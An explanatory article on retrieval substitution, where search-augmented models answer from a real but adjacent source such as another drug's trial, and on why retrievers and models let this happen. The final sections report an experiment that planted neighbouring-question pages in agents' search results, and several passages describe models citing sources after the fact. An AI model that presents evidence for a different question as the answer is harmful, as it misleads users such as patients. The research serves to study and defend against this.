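# Retrieval substitution: when search-augmented models answer from the wrong source

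## What is retrieval substitution?

Retrieval substitution is an error made by AI systems that search for documents before answering a question. The system finds a real document about something close to what the user asked, answers from that document, and presents the result as an answer to the original question.

Suppose someone with type 2 diabetes asks a chatbot with web search whether ertugliflozin, a glucose-lowering drug, reduces deaths from cardiovascular disease. The search returns a trial of empagliflozin, another drug of the same class, in which cardiovascular deaths were 38% lower than on placebo. The chatbot replies that ertugliflozin cuts cardiovascular deaths by 38% and links to the empagliflozin trial report. A reader who follows the link finds the right disease, the right outcome and the 38% figure, but for the wrong drug. In ertugliflozin's own trial of 8,246 patients, the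 rate of cardiovascular death was 8% lower than on placebo, with a confidence interval from 23% lower to 11% higher, so the result is compatible with no effect.

### From question to citation

Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes its answer with retrieved passages in its input. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) breaks the basic version into three steps. A retriever scores the passages in a collection against the query q and returns the k highest-scoring ones, R(q) = d₁, …, dₖ. The system then builds a prompt from those passages, the question, and an instruction to answer from the texts. Finally, a language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of each token, p(xᵢ | R(q), instruction, q, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), depends on the passages, the instruction, the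 question, and the tokens already written.

The passages are usually fragments, perhaps 100 tokens long, because systems split documents before indexing them. The score estimates a passage's relevance by measuring its similarity to the query. Many systems add a reranker, which reorders the passages before the model reads them. In a search agent, the model also decides when to search, writes its own queries and reads results over several steps, so it can drop a qualifier from the user's question before the search begins.

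None of the three basic steps compares the drug in the question with the drug in the passage. As Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the designer gives an off-the-shelf model the passages and the prompt and hopes it will identify which passages are useful, which it often does. The simplest way to get a citation is to ask for one in the prompt. The link beside a sentence is then more text generated by the model, and it may not show where the sentence came from.

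### Three conditions

Retrieval substitution occurs when a system answers from a real, accurate source about something other than what the user asked about, the difference changes the answer, and the answer does not mention the difference. The intended source is the document that would have answered the question (here, the ertugliflozin trial). An adjacent document is the one the system used instead, which may differ from the intended source in entity, date, version, jurisdiction or some other condition.

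Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) define this mismatch formally in *MisleadQA*, a dataset for testing how language models handle misleading passages. A question asks for a value at a scope s, the set of qualifiers that fix the answer, such as an entity, a time and a place. The correct value is v(s). A passage is a pair ⟨s′, v′⟩, a stated scope and a stated value. It is true if v′ = v(s′), and in scope if s′ = s. An adjacent document is true but out of scope, with v(s′) different from v(s). In one of their examples, the question asks for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, and the passage correctly gives the wage for January 1, 2016.

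The definition requires the two values to differ because otherwise every citation to last year's edition of an unchanged rule would count as an error, which seems too strict. However, this requirement excludes cases where a system answers from the wrong year and happens to be right. It also means that nobody can classify a case as substitution without knowing the correct answer.

The same notation distinguishes substitution from the use of a false source. A web page that wrongly credits ertugliflozin with a 38% reduction has the right scope but the wrong value, and fact-checking the page would expose the error. The empagliflozin trial is sound, so a fact-check of it would not catch the substitution.

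Invented references are easier to detect than substituted sources. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) recounts *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the court sanctioned them. Looking up the decisions is enough to catch that kind of error, but not an answer drawn from the wrong real document.

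Misreading the right source is more similar to retrieval substitution. The ertugliflozin trial found a 30% lower rate of hospitalization for heart failure. A model that reported this as 30% fewer deaths would have found the correct document but misreported the outcome. The two errors are hard to separate here, since an outcome is also a condition that changes the answer. But a model that misread the right source needs to reread it, and searching further would not help.

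A system can also be open about the substitution. It may reply that it found no trial of ertugliflozin, but that a trial of a related drug, empagliflozin, found 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths. This is a good answer even though the search was incomplete, and a doctor may well want it. Taranukhin and Shwartz say that a legal AI system without a fitting source can narrow its claim, ask for missing facts, warn the user, correct a false premise or abstain. In their main example, a user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. There is a 30-day rule, but the deadline is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone on day 40 who believes the 30-day answer would give up an appeal they could still file. A blanket refusal would avoid giving the false deadline but would also withhold the true one, and Taranukhin and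 Shwartz do not accept it as a solution.

### Support, faithfulness and subject

Researchers who evaluate citations mostly check citation support, which is whether the cited document states or implies the claim attached to it. Citation faithfulness is stricter because it also requires that the document influenced what the model wrote.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate the difference between supported and faithful citations with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model has two documents, one stating that the capital of Germany is Berlin and the other that Berlin has the best night-life. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is both supported and faithful. If the model instead produces the answer from its training and then finds that the first document agrees,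 it may cite that document, and the reader sees the same text. That citation is supported but unfaithful. If the model cites the night-life document because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is neither supported nor faithful. Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for citing a document after already settling on the answer, and their experiments with one commercial model suggest that it is common.

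Their definition has three parts. Take a statement s and the set A of documents that the system retrieved. A citation of document a for statement s is faithful if

- a belongs to A,
- a supports s, and
- a had a causal effect on s.

A person with the retrieved documents can check membership and support by reading, but the causal part leaves no trace in the finished answer. Some earlier papers use "faithfulness" to mean only support, so a system with a high faithfulness score may not have passed any causal test.

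This definition doesn't include the user's question. Suppose the chatbot had written that cardiovascular deaths were 38% lower on treatment than on placebo, without naming a drug, and had cited the empagliflozin trial. The trial was among the retrieved documents, it supports the sentence, and the chatbot wrote the sentence from it. The citation would be faithful on all three counts, but the user would still be misled about ertugliflozin.

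If the sentence does name ertugliflozin, a checker that reads the whole sentence should find that the cited report doesn't support it. But Wallat and colleagues point out that models often attach a citation to only a single word or short phrase, two to four tokens on average in their data, so someone has to reconstruct the full claim from the surrounding text. A checker that looks only for "38%" will find it in the empagliflozin report, whichever drug the user had in mind.

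So the subject needs its own check. Taranukhin and Shwartz score the 30-day answer on four points. It passes two, because the rule exists and is on topic, but fails the other two, because the rule doesn't apply to the facts or support the answer. The table gives a similar breakdown of the drug question, with a column for whether the model used the source.

| Answer to "Does ertugliflozin reduce cardiovascular deaths?" | Source exists | Source supports the sentence | Same subject as the question | Model used the source |
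|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the ertugliflozin result, taken from the ertugliflozin trial | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gives the ertugliflozin result from memory, then cites the trial | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Takes the trial's figure for hospitalizations as a figure for deaths | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Credits ertugliflozin with the empagliflozin result | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
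| Gives the empagliflozin result without naming the drug | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Says it found only an empagliflozin trial, and gives that result | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Cites a trial that nobody ran | Fail | Fail | n/a | n/a |

The answer that leaves out the drug's name and the answer that openly offers empagliflozin get identical marks. They differ only in the wording around the result, so a subject check that ignores the wording would penalize the honest answer as well as the misleading one.

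### Other names, and a place among RAG errors

"Retrieval substitution" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term. Research groups have met the problem in different settings and given it different names. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) uses its title for clinical answers that present one drug's evidence as another's. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses its title for search agents that reuse the answer from a similar question. Taranukhin and Shwartz use the term "near-miss authority", and Wang and colleagues refer to "out-of-scope" or "near-miss" context. *ComposeRAG* (2025) calls the problem "misidentification under semantic similarity" and gives the example of a model that found a 2010 soundtrack album called *Valentine's Day*, mistook it for the work in the question, and used the album's release date in a comparison.

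Some of the names are broader than substitution. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, calls any proposition "misgrounded" if its cited source does not support it, and reserves "fabricated" for sources that do not exist. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions for AI agents, uses "wrong-paper citation" just as broadly. A judge model given the title and abstract of each cited record rated 15.9% of 4,649 real citations as not supporting their claims. Some of those papers were presumably near misses and others may have had little to do with the claim, so the figure is not a rate of substitution.

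Other labels describe the kind of mix-up. *A-RAG* (2026) reports "entity confusion" as a leading cause of error in a system that runs its own searches. *CounterRefine* (2026) describes "relation confusion" and "event mismatch" in a system that searches a second time to test its draft answer. In those cases, the second search returned a fact about a neighbouring relation, milestone or date, and the system dropped its correct draft answer.

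The most detailed general classification of RAG errors has no separate category for substitution. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2026) built a RAG system like those companies use and sorted its mistakes into 16 types across four stages: chunking (cutting up the documents), retrieval, reranking and generation. Several types come close to substitution. In "low relevance", the retriever returns passages only loosely related to the query, and in "low precision", the reranker passes irrelevant ones to the model. At the generation stage, "misinterpretation" means that the model misuses the retrieved text, and "contextual misalignment" means that its response is factual and comes from related material but does not address the query. "Abstention failure" means that the system answers when it should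 have declined.

One of their low-precision examples shows that a slight resemblance can be enough to cause substitution. The system was asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on. The collection did not contain the answer, but some highly ranked passages mentioned New York, and the system answered with the New York Stock Exchange.

Leung and colleagues also counted how often each type of error occurred. A model judge marked 832 of the system's answers to 3,108 English questions as wrong, and an automatic classifier assigned each wrong answer a main error type. Misinterpretation accounted for 178, low relevance for 33, contextual misalignment for 14, and low precision and abstention failure for 6 each. The most common type, with 229, was "missed retrieval", where the search failed to find passages that were in the collection. These counts are rough because the classifier's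 labels matched those of human annotators only 40.3% of the time.

They also don't measure how often the system answered from an adjacent document, because the classification sorts errors by cause, meaning the earliest stage that went wrong. If the ertugliflozin trial had been in the collection but the search had missed it, the chatbot's answer would most naturally count as missed retrieval, and a developer would fix the search. The same answer would be an abstention failure if the trial had never been in the collection, and the developer would instead teach the model to decline.

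## Why does search return a neighbouring document?

A retriever ranks documents by how closely they resemble the query, which it measures mainly by counting shared words or comparing embeddings. Both methods can give very little weight to the name or date that determines the answer, so a document about the wrong drug or the wrong year can rank above the right one, especially if it covers the same topic and answers the same kind of question.

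### Keyword scoring

Keyword search scores a document by the query words it contains, and rarer words count for more. In the version Jurafsky and Martin describe, the weight of a word t is its inverse document frequency, idf(t) = log₁₀(N / df(t)), where N is the number of documents in the collection and df(t) is the number that contain t. Among Shakespeare's 37 plays, "Romeo" appears in one and has a weight of 1.57, while "good" appears in all of them and has a weight of 0. BM25, the usual keyword method, multiplies each weight by a factor for how often the word occurs in the document, adjusts for the document's length, and adds up the results. In its simplest setting, repetition doesn't count, and the score is the sum of the weights of the query words in the document.

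For the question about California's minimum wage in 2015, suppose the collection has a million pages. "California" and "minimum" each occur in 10,000 pages (a weight of 2), "wage" in 1,000 (a weight of 3) and "2015" in 100,000 (a weight of 1). A page about the 2016 wage that never mentions 2015 scores 7 out of 8, while a page that gives the 2015 figure but says "pay" instead of "wage" scores 5. The year determines the answer, but it adds the least to the score because it is the most common term. In practice, the 2016 page may well mention 2015 for comparison and score the full 8.

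Keyword search handles rare names better. If "ertugliflozin" occurs in 100 of the million pages, it has a weight of 4, and a page about empagliflozin needs several other matching words to make up the difference. So keyword search is bad at telling years apart but fairly good at telling drugs apart, provided the page uses the same name as the query. A page that uses only ertugliflozin's brand name, Steglatro, scores nothing for the word "ertugliflozin".

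### Embedding search

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. This allows a search for "wage" to find a page about "pay". The system embeds every passage in advance, embeds the query when it arrives, and usually scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|) = Σ qᵢdᵢ / (√Σqᵢ² · √Σdᵢ²)

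The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Every component goes into the same sum, so a match on the topic can make up for a mismatch on the entity.

In a toy example, each vector has three components, for topic, question type and entity. The query's vector is (3, 2, 1). One page fits the question but is about another entity, so its vector is (3, 2, −1). Another page is about the right entity but addresses the question only in passing, so its vector is (1, 1, 2).

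- Wrong entity: (9 + 4 − 1) / (√14 · √14) = 12/14 ≈ 0.86
- Right entity: (3 + 2 + 2) / (√14 · √6) = 7/9.17 ≈ 0.76

The page on the wrong entity ranks first because the entity accounts for only a small share, w, of the query's squared length: 1 unit of 14, or about 7%. If a page matches the query in everything except the sign of the entity component, the cosine is 1 − 2w, so the wrong entity lowers the score by only 0.14. The page on the right entity loses more than that because it contains little about the question. If the entity component were doubled, making the query (3, 2, 2) and the wrong page (3, 2, −2), the wrong page would score 0.53 and the right one 0.89.

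Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of components, and none of them corresponds exactly to the entity. How much weight a name gets depends on what the model learned in training, so the toy example shows only that the error is possible, and experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

### Names and numbers

Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, tested retrievers on entities that share a name. They collected groups of these entities, which they called AmbER sets, from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used Wikipedia page views to find the most popular entity in each group. They kept only facts that point to one member of the group and used templates to turn them into about 79,000 queries. For example, "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" is about a trombonist, but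 one retriever, BLINK, ranked the president's page first and the trombonist's sixth.

The table gives the results for the 5,942 questions about people. "Confusion" is the share of questions for which a namesake's page ranked above the right one.

| Retriever | Right page first, most popular person | Right page first, others | Confusion, most popular person | Confusion, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
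| TF-IDF (keywords) | 28.2% | 7.3% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR (embeddings) | 19.6% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK (links names to entities) | 40.5% | 24.6% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg (links names to entities) | 77.1% | 59.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

Keyword search had by far the most confusion, which makes sense because namesakes match the query's name equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the more popular person may also have had a longer page with more matching words. The questions were clear enough. Seven people, given three candidate pages for each of about 120 questions, picked the right page every time for questions about people and 97.9% of the time for other entities. The best retriever scored 79.6% and 74.1% respectively on the same task. These systems are more than five years old, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest.

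Modern embeddings can fail to distinguish documents that differ in only one detail. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, built collections of near-identical statements and found that embedding search ranked the right statement first only 20% of the time, no better than picking at random among the lookalikes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 1,000 such statements in its prompt, returned the right value every time, including for pairs that gave one cancer drug's strength against two different proteins. That suggests the text contains enough information to tell the statements apart, but some of it is lost when an embedding model compresses each statement into one vector. Zahn and Chana wrote the statements to be confusable and are promoting a rival method based on exact lookup, so 20% is closer to a worst case than to a typical rate.

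Numbers seem to be especially hard for embedding models. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 financial questions, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two answers that differed only in a number, here a 20% stake and a 5% stake, and a model was right if it placed the correct answer closer to the question. Average accuracy was 54%, where guessing would give 50%. On four-digit integers it was exactly 50%.

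Although a year is a four-digit integer, the results from Deng and colleagues don't show that embeddings cannot tell 2015 from 2016. The study left dates out, and its questions require comparing the sizes of numbers. A search for 2015 only needs to find the same number again, which may well be easier.

Embedding models can miss an entity even when the passage is short. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested leading embedding models on image captions and found that they often missed entities and events the captions described. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, and that a simple classifier can partly predict which entities are affected.

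### How the page is written

In the toy example, the right page ranked lower because it contained little about the question. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, found that real retrievers' scores also depend on where and how a page states the answer. They turned facts from annotated Wikipedia articles into questions and, for each test, edited the articles into 250 pairs of pages that differed in one respect. Pages scored higher when the answer came at the start, when there was little other text, when the entity's name appeared more often, and when its spelling matched the query. For example, a page with the name "Seyhun" scored higher for the question "When was Seyhun born?" than the same page with "Houshang Seyhoun".

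The researchers then combined several of these effects. In each pair of pages, one named the entity three times but did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and the same four after it. Eight retrievers scored the page with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of the pairs.

This result shows how an intended source can fall below other documents in the ranking. It does not test substitution, because the pages are artificial and the page without the answer was still about the right entity. The spelling effect could also cause substitution directly, since a namesake whose name matches the query exactly has an advantage over the right person if that person's page spells the name differently.

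Ordinary searches also rank good documents low. In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024) searched 21 million Wikipedia passages for 948 ambiguous questions, each with five reference passages that help answer it. One retriever returned 39% of the reference passages in its top 10 results and 69% in its top 100. Another returned 45% and 74%. Across their datasets, reference passages typically ranked between 7th and 13th, so a system that passes only the top five results to the model would omit many of them.

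### No signal that the source is missing

A top-k retriever returns k documents whether or not any of them answers the question. If the ertugliflozin trial is not in the collection, the empagliflozin trial moves up, and the language model receives a list in the usual format, with no sign that the best document is missing. In the toy example, deleting the right page leaves the wrong one in first place with the same score of 0.86.

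Discarding results below a minimum score would not solve the problem, because a cutoff low enough to keep the right page at 0.76 would also keep the wrong page at 0.86. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with names. Dot-product scores for similar names, such as John Adams and John Hamm, overlapped with those for identical names, so no clear threshold separated them. Cosine similarity worked much better, but that test compared names with exact copies of themselves, and a useful page is never an exact copy of the question.

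The intended source may be missing from the search index. A publisher may tell crawlers to stay out or put the article behind a paywall, the search engine may not have visited the site since the document appeared, or the study may never have been done. If the full report of one drug's trial is behind a paywall and a press release about a competing drug is free, the search engine can only return the press release.

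Search agents and other systems that shorten the user's question into a query can also lose the distinction before the search starts. If a rewrite turns "Does ertugliflozin reduce cardiovascular deaths?" into "diabetes drug cardiovascular deaths", the toy query becomes (3, 2, 0). The wrong page now scores 0.96 and the right one 0.57, so the gap grows from 0.10 to about 0.40. A better retriever cannot recover the drug's name once the rewrite has dropped it, so even a perfect page on the right drug, with the vector (3, 2, 1), would only tie with the wrong page at 0.96.

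### Passages without their titles, and documents that are nearly identical

The fragments that RAG systems search often don't name their subject. A trial report may name the drug in its title but refer only to "the treatment group" in its results paragraph. A legal subsection that sets out an exception may make no sense without the provision above it, and *StrucChunk* (2026) calls such fragments orphaned chunks. News reports often leave out the date because readers know when they are reading. *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications* (2026) put the missing time expressions back, and this improved searches for time-limited questions in many of the settings tried, which included two keyword methods and six embedding models.

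The problem gets worse when a collection contains many documents written from the same template. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) measured document-level retrieval mismatch, the proportion of the top k passages that do not come from the document containing the answer. They cut contracts and privacy policies into 500-character passages, embedded them, and searched by cosine similarity. On non-disclosure agreements, in a pool of 362 documents, the mismatch rate was over 95%.

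One test query asks whether Evelozcity's non-disclosure agreement lets the recipient independently develop similar information. The top result was the heading of an agreement from a different company, ROI Corporation. The correct passage is a clause about information "independently developed by or for the Recipient", which does not contain the word "Evelozcity". Other agreements are likely to contain an almost identical clause, so even a retriever that matched company names perfectly could not pick the right one from its text alone. Adding a short summary of the whole document before each passage supplied the missing name and roughly halved the mismatch rate across the four kinds of document tested.

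The 95% figure counts passages, not questions, so it does not mean that the right agreement was absent for 95% of the questions. Some mismatch is unavoidable when k is large. Reuter and colleagues used values of k up to 64, and an agreement of 10,000 characters has only 20 passages, so at least 44 of the top 64 must come from other documents. They measured only the search, not the answers a model would have written from the results.

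Other collections are similarly repetitive. In *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering*, Choe, Kim and Jung (2025) assembled 1,595 questions over 145,897 filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They blame shared boilerplate and similar tables for searches that return near-duplicate text. In European Union law, *LegalPincite* (2026) reports that for about 67% of the queries it examined, at least one irrelevant paragraph was more similar to the query than any relevant one.

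Successive versions of a document are an extreme case, since most of the text may not change. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who asks how stable a function is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript. A standard search returned passages from versions 14.21.3, 15.14.0 and 16.20.2. The newest marks the function as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it, while the earlier two do not. Each passage is accurate for its own version, and the version number may be the only part of the query that distinguishes them.

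### Is a single vector too small?

Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from a basic limit on embeddings. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that a retriever needs vectors of a certain length to be able to return every possible set of k documents from a collection of n. If every document in the set must outscore every other document by at least 2γ, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

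d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. The idea behind the proof is that each set needs its own query vector, that the query vectors for any two sets must be at least 2γ apart, and that only a limited number of such points fit on a sphere in d dimensions. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the minimum is 52 dimensions for k = 10 and 425 for k = 100. Embeddings in web search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096, so the bound is not a practical obstacle to returning ten documents. Weller and colleagues expect real models to need far more dimensions than the minimum.

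A test called LIMIT contains 50,000 short profiles of invented people and the things they like. Each query asks who likes a certain thing, and exactly two profiles are correct. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100 results. In a version with 46 profiles, the best model found under 60% of the correct profiles in its top two results. The test resembles the situation behind substitution because all the documents have the same form and only a detail separates the right ones from the rest.

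But the small version of LIMIT fits into 12 dimensions if one adjusts the vectors directly instead of producing them with a language model. The models that failed had at least 1,024 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) also argues against a hard limit. It proves that the number of dimensions needed for the best possible embeddings grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. This is compatible with the earlier bound, which also grows logarithmically with the size of the collection when k is fixed.

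*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) provides the clearest evidence about the cause. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues kept the document vectors fixed and calculated, for each query, a vector that would rank the right documents as high as possible. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors could find at least 95% of the right documents. The query vectors that models produced rarely found more than 50%, and often found less than 25%.

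Training on similar queries did not help much. On LIMIT, the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new queries, although both sets drew on the same 46 documents. So the document vectors often contain the necessary distinctions, but the model fails to turn the query into a vector that uses them. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that their training setup may account for part of the gap. If they are right that the main problem is the query vector, longer vectors alone would not stop a search for one drug from returning another.

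### How far newer retrievers and rerankers have closed the gap

One alternative is to keep a separate vector for each token instead of one for the whole text. A multi-vector retriever compares each token of the query with the most similar token in the passage, so a name doesn't have to share a vector with the topic. After training on LIMIT, a model of this type found 99.8% of the right documents for new queries, compared with 6.8% for the single-vector model. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved that for some collections a single vector would have to be exponentially large to rank the relevant documents first, while multi-vector embeddings of moderate size are enough. But the approach does not remove every bias. The eight retrievers that Fayyaz and colleagues tested with artificial pages included a multi-vector one, ColBERTv2, which chose the page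 with the answer only 7.6% of the time.

Combining embeddings with keyword search takes less computation and helps with exact names. The keyword method BM25 was close to perfect on LIMIT, but its score fell by more than 89% when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version with synonyms. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) illustrates how embeddings and keyword search fail on different names. Embeddings connect "OKC" with "Oklahoma City" but may not connect the typo "Montegomery" with "Montgomery", and matching by short strings of letters does the reverse.

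Keyword search helped only a little in the legal collections. Reuter and colleagues added BM25 to their system after they had attached the summaries. As they raised the weight of keywords from 0 to 75%, the system found the right contract slightly more often, with the mismatch rate falling from 19.3% to 18.2%. But it had more trouble finding the right clause within the contract, and the share of the relevant text it retrieved fell from 41.8% to 36.6%.

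Developers can also train an embedding model to separate lookalikes. *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution* (2026) reports that training on triplets of records widened the gap between true duplicates and very similar records of different entities. The training requires examples from the domain, which a general web search engine may not have for every kind of name.

Rerankers offer the largest improvement, because the model reads the query and the documents together instead of compressing them into vectors. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries from the small version of LIMIT, and it answered every query correctly. Current models are stronger than that 2025 model, so telling similar documents apart in a short list of candidates looks largely solvable.

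*FinSAgent* (2026) describes a search for the main risks facing Zeekr, a Chinese maker of electric cars. A reranker that scored passages by similarity of meaning ranked generic text about listing rules and data regulations above passages about the company's own risks, such as its dependence on sales in China. Both kinds of passage are about risk, and the score did not reflect which was specific to Zeekr.

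A reranker can only reorder the documents that the first search returns. Running it on the whole collection for every query would be far too slow, so production systems rerank perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred candidates. If the ertugliflozin trial is not among them, even an excellent reranker may put the empagliflozin trial first, and the language model then has to detect that the drug is different.

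## Why does the model accept evidence for a slightly different question?

An adjacent document does no harm if the model notices the mismatch. A chatbot that receives only the empagliflozin trial can still reply that it found nothing on ertugliflozin. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models often fail to do this mainly because they struggle to disregard a passage that looks like an answer, and because many of them answer even when they have no relevant evidence. In long searches they may also lose track of the exact question, though the evidence for that is weaker.

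### The lazy grounding experiment

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues planted documents about neighbouring questions in AI agents' search results and counted how often the agents gave the answer to the neighbouring question. They call this failure lazy grounding.

Each test starts with a benchmark question q, whose correct answer is a. A language model, GPT-5.4, changes one condition to make a new question q′ with a different answer b. The model might substitute another attribute of the same thing, narrow the scope, flip a qualifier or shift a date by one. For example, one benchmark question asks how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa published between 2000 and 2009, and the answer is 3. Starting the period in 2001 changes the answer to 2.

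A separate verifier, also running on GPT-5.4, accepts a rewrite only if b is a supported answer to q′, a no longer answers q′, and q′ has a single definite answer. When a draft fails, the generator gets feedback on why and tries again, up to nine drafts per question.

The researchers then made ten records for each question, designed to look like ordinary search results. Each had a title, a web address, a snippet and a page that stated the new question and its answer. The ten pages worded the question differently but all gave the same answer.

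Zhang and colleagues intercepted the agents' searches rather than publishing these pages, because pages aimed at benchmark questions could spoil later tests. For each query, their system fetched ten real results from Google, added the ten planted records, sorted them all by embedding similarity to the query, and returned the top ten. For the BrowseComp+ benchmark, it searched the benchmark's own document collection instead of Google.

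Let M(q; C) be the agent's final answer to q when it searches the collection C, and let D be the planted documents. The three measures are:

- clean accuracy, Pr[M(q; C) = a], which is how often the agent is right with ordinary search results
- augmented accuracy, Pr[M(q; C ∪ D) = a], which is how often it is right once the planted documents are in the collection
- adoption, Pr[M(q; C ∪ D) = b], which is how often it gives the neighbouring question's answer

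Measuring accuracy alone would miss part of the effect. An agent that would have been wrong anyway can switch to b without its accuracy falling, and an agent that was right can switch to an answer that is neither a nor b.

Three people checked a sample of 40 rewrites. In all 40, b was the wrong answer to the original question, so an agent that gave it was wrong. But they could confirm that b correctly answered the new question in only 34. So some of the planted pages were probably false, and the experiment is not quite a pure test of true documents.

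### How often agents took the neighbouring answer

The study tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for web research. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, three times with the planted documents and three times without. The table gives clean accuracy, then augmented accuracy, with adoption in brackets, all in percent. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

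| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| xbench | 69.3 → 52.0 (27.0) | 65.0 → 52.7 (23.0) | 74.3 → 71.0 (7.7) |
| GAIA | 66.0 → 57.3 (17.7) | 59.0 → 53.3 (22.0) | 62.3 → 57.0 (10.7) |
| BrowseComp+ | 27.0 → 19.3 (36.3) | 31.7 → 22.0 (29.0) | 43.0 → 52.3 (5.0) |
| HLE | 28.7 → 26.7 (17.7) | 30.7 → 24.3 (15.0) | 46.7 → 44.7 (13.7) |

Adoption occurred in all 12 model-benchmark pairs, and accuracy fell in 11 of them. The mean change across all 12 was a loss of 5.9 points, but the models differed widely. Tongyi lost 8.9 points on average and GPT-5 mini lost 8.5, while Gemini lost only 0.3 because its gain on BrowseComp+ offset its losses elsewhere. With 100 questions per benchmark, the smaller losses could be noise, and only six of the 11 have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero.

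In nine of the 12 pairs, agents adopted the neighbouring answer more often on questions they had already got wrong without the planted pages. On xbench, Tongyi did so for 41.3% of those questions and 20.7% of the ones it had got right. Some of these agents might have given the neighbouring answer even without the planted pages. The results list always had ten entries, so every planted record that made the list pushed out a real page. Part of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from the missing pages rather than from agents misusing the evidence they had.

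Tongyi and Gemini started from similar accuracy on xbench, but Tongyi lost 17.3 points and Gemini lost 3.3. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 runs of each model. Planted snippets appeared in the search results every time, but Tongyi opened a planted page in 74 runs and Gemini in only 2. Much of the difference may therefore arise when the agent chooses what to read. The researchers don't know the cause, but suggest it could be how each model uses its tools, keeps track of context or was trained.

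None of these three models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the rates may not carry over to those. Zhang and colleagues measured what agents do with neighbouring evidence once they have it. They acknowledge that they did not test real indexing or ranking, so the study does not show whether a real search would return such evidence. The planted records were close copies of the question and competed on similarity alone, while a real search engine has to index a page first and may also consider its freshness and the reputation of its source.

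### How the errors happen

In the simplest cases, the agent copies the answer to a similar question. Zhang and colleagues illustrate lazy grounding with an agent that has to name the official winner of the Oscar for Best Picture. The agent finds an accurate record of the film initially announced as the winner and gives that film instead. In another case, Tongyi had to find how many new academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024. It gave the 2023 figure, 108, instead of the correct answer, 123.

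Tongyi sometimes found the right subject and still gave the wrong answer. One question described a former surgeon with a published berry compote recipe and asked for the person's name. Tongyi correctly identified Casey Means, then answered "Calley Means", her brother's name, because a planted page contained the answer to a question about him.

A planted page can also mislead an agent that doesn't copy the page's answer. One question asked for the identification number of the heaviest chemical in a certain group in PubChem, a public database of chemicals. The correct answer was 4192, but the planted page gave that chemical's molecular weight, 325.8. Tongyi noted that 325.8 looked like a molecular weight and not an identification number. But it then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the identification number of a different chemical, 160966. This case doesn't count as adoption,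 because the final answer wasn't 325.8.

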